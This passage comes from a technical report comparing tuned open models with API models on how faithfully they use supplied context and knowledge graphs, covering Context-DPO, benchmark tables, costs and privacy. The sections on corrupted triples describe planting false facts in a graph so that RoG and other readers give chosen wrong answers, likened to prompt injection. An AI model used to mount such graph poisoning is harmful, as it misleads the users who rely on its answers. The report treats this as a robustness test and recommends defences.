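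The SQuAD result should concern anyone training on WebQSP or CWQ, because many questions in these datasets are about famous people and places. A developer can easily apply the remedy to graph data by running the model on each training question without the subgraph and dropping the questions it answers correctly.

Adding false facts to the training data is a less reliable way to counter the drift towards memory. When Goyal and colleagues added altered passages equal to 10% of one dataset, the model relied more on altered biographies but not on altered quotations, and its SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) still uses such examples for this purpose.

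Other studies differ on how tuning affects the use of context. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models got worse at using supplied text when the prompt followed the chat format. An earlier version of the paper (2024) found that few examples in three instruction datasets depended on context, and that marking those examples during training improved results on tasks that required context. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues) found that models trained with context attended to it more and relied less on memory.

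Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, got a similar result with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on exam questions, each with eight documents, and varied how many came from the question's subject. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the inversion, because the exam questions were hard and the models probably needed the documents, whereas the decline in Goyal and colleagues' experiments came from examples where the context was redundant.

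### Context-DPO

A more direct method is to train a model to prefer the supplied facts to its own. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for this from 30,295 Wikidata triples about popular entities. GPT-4 wrote passages containing the true facts, and a program then replaced the key entities with false ones. The benchmark, ConFiQA, has 18,000 questions in three equal sets: single-hop questions with a false fact, multi-hop questions with one false fact, and multi-hop questions with every fact false.

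Context-DPO uses the standard DPO loss, and its effect comes from the choice of training pairs. If the passage puts James Cameron's birthplace in Queensland, the reasoning in the preferred response goes from Queensland to "Australia", while in the rejected one it goes from Ontario to "Canada". InstructGraph's preference training has a nearly opposite aim, since its preferred response identifies the false fact and gives "Canada".

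Each pair of figures gives the percentage of responses that followed the false passage, first for one-hop questions and then for multi-hop questions with every fact false. The reworded prompt presents the passage as someone's statement and asks for an answer based on it.

| Model | Plain prompt | Reworded prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 / 38.8 | 77.3 / 50.7 | 63.2 / 39.3 | 92.3 / 52.7 |
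| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 / 21.7 | 32.7 / 13.0 | 36.9 / 23.5 | 69.7 / 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 / 14.1 | 60.3 / 26.7 | 39.4 / 13.8 | 78.6 / 46.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 / 10.0 | 58.0 / 31.0 | 24.8 / 11.5 | 74.3 / 54.9 |
| GPT-4 | 32.6 / 8.7 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.4 / 21.1 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 12.1 / 1.6 | – | – | – |

Context-DPO had the largest effect on every open model, which is good evidence that training can change how much a model relies on supplied facts. The paper also concludes that ordinary fine-tuning isn't enough, but the evidence for this is weak. The fine-tuned models had trained on responses that followed the passage, yet their scores changed by less than two points on nearly every measure, so the training may have been too light.

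The API results don't show that tuning puts open models ahead. Even before any special training, most of the open models followed one-hop passages more often than GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did. Bi and colleagues observe that larger and more advanced models tended to be less faithful to the context. Their scoring also doesn't count a response as faithful if it mentions the true answer, so a model that answered "Australia, according to the passage, although Cameron was born in Canada" would fail. API models have also changed. In Jeripity Venkata's 2026 test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always followed a false sentence. That test was easier, but GPT-4o's 12.1% doesn't represent API models in general.

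### Transfer to other graphs and wordings

Context-DPO generalized well to questions from another source. On altered passages from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the trained models followed the passage 88.9–98.4% of the time, up from 50.8–60.7% before training. However, the test used prose and swapped entities, as the training had.

There is less evidence for graphs. Yan and colleagues trained EoG on one benchmark and tested it on others. It did better than a version trained only to imitate worked solutions, and it kept more of its accuracy from the training benchmark. But these benchmarks all cover general knowledge, and CWQ builds on WebQSP's questions, so the tests are weak evidence of how EoG would do on a company's private graph with its own relations.

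New wording is a more serious problem. Training Llama 2 on a connectivity question about numbered nodes barely improved its performance on the same question about friendships. *GTEval* found that some models with graph tokens gave the same answer even when the instruction was changed to mean the opposite. A developer who trains on the actual graph and on typical user questions relies less on the model's ability to generalize, but has to test again whenever the graph or the questions change.

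Training for faithfulness can also damage other abilities. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), a Vicuna 7B model became more faithful after training on tasks with a context, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. The score still fell considerably among responses of similar length. Bi and colleagues found little change on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions but doesn't measure how well a model follows varied instructions.

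### What an API customer can do instead

API customers can already meet some definitions of faithfulness. Structured output can nearly guarantee evidence faithfulness, and Canedo's models scored about 0.9 on that measure with only a prompt. A program can also check a written path against the graph and request another response if a step is missing from the graph. This takes longer than blocking the wrong token during generation, but it works with any model.

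Prompting can also make models rely more on the context they are given. On Natural Questions, Bi and colleagues' reworded prompt achieved 71% to 85% of the gain from Context-DPO, depending on the model. It worked less well on ConFiQA, where it made Llama 3 follow the passage less often. They tried it only on open models, so its effect on API models is unknown.

Fine-tuning through a vendor's API could in principle use the same examples as an open model's training. On the connectivity task, GPT-3.5 tuned through OpenAI's API performed much better on the new wording than Llama 2 did. That task didn't involve knowledge graphs, but the result undermines the idea that API models can't learn from graph training. In practice, vendors rarely offer tuning for their strongest models and can withdraw it.

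Some techniques, such as inserting graph tokens or checking every token against a large graph, still need open weights. That is a good reason to choose an open model, but it doesn't show that an API model will use a graph less faithfully.

### Nine published comparisons

Each study below compares a tuned open model with an untuned API model. The year after an API model's name is its release year.

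| Study | Tuned open model | API model | Trained on the benchmark's own training data or tasks? | Same graph or text for both? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | Llama 2 7B | ChatGPT (2022) | Yes | No, ChatGPT had only the question | Accuracy |
| InstructGraph | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 (2023) | Yes | Yes | Accuracy and similar task scores |
| GraphWiz | Llama 2, Mistral | GPT-4 (2023) | Yes | Yes | Accuracy |
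| Bi and colleagues | Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, Qwen2 | GPT-4 (2023), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Yes | Yes, as prose | Context dependence |
| *GTEval* | Six models with graph tokens | GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4o (2024) | Yes | No, the API models had text | Accuracy, response to altered instructions |
| *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o (2024), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Yes | Yes | Accuracy |
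| Zhao and colleagues | RoG's Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 (2023) | Yes | Yes | Accuracy with true and false triples |
| Yan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Accuracy |
| Kansal and Jha | Qwen3 14B | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Yes | Neither had a graph | Accuracy |

Six of the nine compare the two kinds of model on accuracy alone. None of them checks, for both kinds of model, whether a written path exists in the graph or whether the cited facts were in the prompt. Vendors have since released newer models than the API models in the table.

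In all nine comparisons, only the open model had been trained for the test. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 scored 20 points higher than Llama 2 7B when both were given the same paths and neither was tuned. Tuning raised Llama 2's score by 29 points, which put it 9 points ahead of the untuned GPT-4. The lead therefore came from tuning, and the experiment didn't test how much tuning would have raised GPT-4's score.

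The scoring can add to the tuned models' advantage. Zhang and colleagues, who audited WebQSP and CWQ, criticise exact matching because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. A model trained on thousands of a benchmark's answers learns the expected wording, while an API model has to infer it from the prompt. The comparisons are good evidence that tuning helps a small model on a familiar benchmark, but not that open models use graphs more faithfully.

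### RoG with corrupted triples

A model that follows the graph closely should also follow its errors. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding up to 20 false triples per question to subgraphs averaging about 4,200 triples. The false triples pointed to five wrong answers chosen in advance, and all the true triples stayed in place. RoG's F1 fell from 70.3 to 38.1 on WebQSP, a relative drop of 46%, and from 54.9 to 36.5 on CWQ. Adding the same number of randomly altered triples lowered the WebQSP score only to 67.4, so most of the damage came from the choice of false facts.

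RoG still found many of the right answers. Its recall on WebQSP fell from 76.1% to 63.9%, while its precision fell from 74.0% to 34.2%. When asked which languages are spoken in Chile, for example, it kept Spanish but added Italian, German and French. A model that faithfully listed everything the corrupted graph supported would score even worse on many questions. If a question has one correct answer and the graph also supports five false ones, listing all six gives a precision of 1/6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.29.

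The attack was also particularly well suited to RoG, because Zhao and colleagues used RoG's own planner to choose where the false triples went. The comparison of readers avoids some of this problem, since all six received the same corrupted paths:

| Model reading the paths | F1, original graph | F1, corrupted graph | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 41.0 | 22.8 | 44% |
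| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 32.0 | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.5 | 36.2 | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 61.3 | 37.3 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.7 | 33.0 | 43% |
| RoG's tuned Llama 2 7B | 70.3 | 38.1 | 46% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models with better graph reasoning are more sensitive to corruption, though they call the differences marginal. The tuned model, RoG, lost the largest share of its score, but the untuned Llama 2, which started with the lowest score, lost almost as large a share. Tuning made RoG much better on a sound graph, and it still had the highest F1 on the corrupted graph, just ahead of GPT-4.

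### When following the graph more closely pays off

Uzunoglu and colleagues found clearer evidence of a trade-off. Their models trained with more relevant documents did significantly worse when the test documents supported a wrong answer or were missing. They argue that a model given useful context during training has less need to store the same information in its weights, so it has less to fall back on. By design, Context-DPO makes a model easier to mislead, since it rewards the model for following false passages. It raised the rate at which Llama 3 followed one-hop falsehoods from 35.8% to 69.7%.

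A simple model shows when this is worth it. Suppose a model follows the graph with probability f and otherwise answers from memory. If the graph is right for a share π of questions and memory for a share m, and these are independent of when the model follows the graph, then

accuracy = f × π + (1 − f) × m

Following the graph more often raises accuracy whenever the graph is more reliable than the model's memory (π > m). If the graph is right 95% of the time and the memory 60%, increasing f from 0.70 to 0.95 raises accuracy from 84.5% to about 93%. But on questions where the graph is wrong, accuracy falls from 18% to 3%, and an attacker who can edit the graph can choose which questions those are.

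Such an attack is hard to notice because a false triple looks like any other fact. Canedo compares write access to a graph with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, but a false triple works without instructions. Whichever model a developer chooses, controlling who can edit the graph and recording where each triple came from will protect more than relying on what the model learned in training.

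### Pairing a tuned model with an API model

GCR combines the two approaches. A small tuned model writes the paths, and an untuned general model chooses the final answer. In Zhao and colleagues' test, with GPT-3.5 as the general model, GCR's F1 on WebQSP fell by only 10%, from 71.1 to 63.9. GCR named a planted answer first on 14% of questions, compared with 43% for RoG.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the general model filtered out false answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the loss depended heavily on what the system retrieved, even when the same model gave the final answer. GPT-3.5 lost 36% of its F1 when it read RoG's paths and 25% when it read SubgraphRAG's separate triples. GCR may have done well partly because the attack followed RoG's plans instead of GCR's.

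Any filtering by the general model also depends on what it learned in training. GPT-3.5 can reject Italian as a language of Chile because its training data included facts about Chile, but that data wouldn't cover a company's suppliers. Pairing two models makes the explanation less certain, because the tuned model generates the path while the API model may base its answer on something else. A path that exists in the graph therefore doesn't show how the system reached its answer.

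### Auditing, privacy and cost

A developer can test most kinds of faithfulness through an API. Checking citations and paths requires only the model's output, and editing a fact to see whether the answer changes requires only control of the prompt. With open weights, the developer can also keep a fixed version and retest it for years, whereas vendors retire models on their own schedule. Open weights also let the developer test whether a written path influenced the answer.

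A model that runs on the developer's own computers is better for privacy, because an API customer sends the vendor every question and its subgraph. A pair of models like GCR's sends only the question and a few paths, though these may still be confidential. Luo and colleagues note that the general model can also be an open one such as Llama 3, in which case no data has to go to a vendor.

Training a small model can take only a few hours, as it did for GCR. Running the model around the clock usually costs more than training it, and someone has to maintain it. Suppose a server costs $2,000 a month and an API charges 0.2 cents per question. The server is cheaper only above a million questions a month, not counting staff. The developer also has to pay for training data and new tests whenever the graph or the questions change much.

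### The best case for each side

A hospital that answers staff questions from its own drug records is close to the ideal user of a tuned open model. The records are confidential, the questions follow a limited number of patterns, and no model has learned the facts elsewhere, so the model's memory is almost useless and following the graph is nearly always right. The hospital can train on its own relations with invented facts, which avoids the redundant examples that cause context-parametric inversion, and it can stop the model from generating any path that isn't in its records. It gives up the general ability of the strongest API models, but looking up which drugs are in stock requires little of that ability.

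An API model suits a publisher whose readers ask about anything in Wikidata. The questions are too varied to train for, and the graph has gaps that a strong model can often fill from memory. The publisher can require citations from the supplied triples, check them with a program and move to a better model without training again. If it also wants the paths to stay inside the graph, it can add a small tuned model to write them and keep the API model for the final answer.
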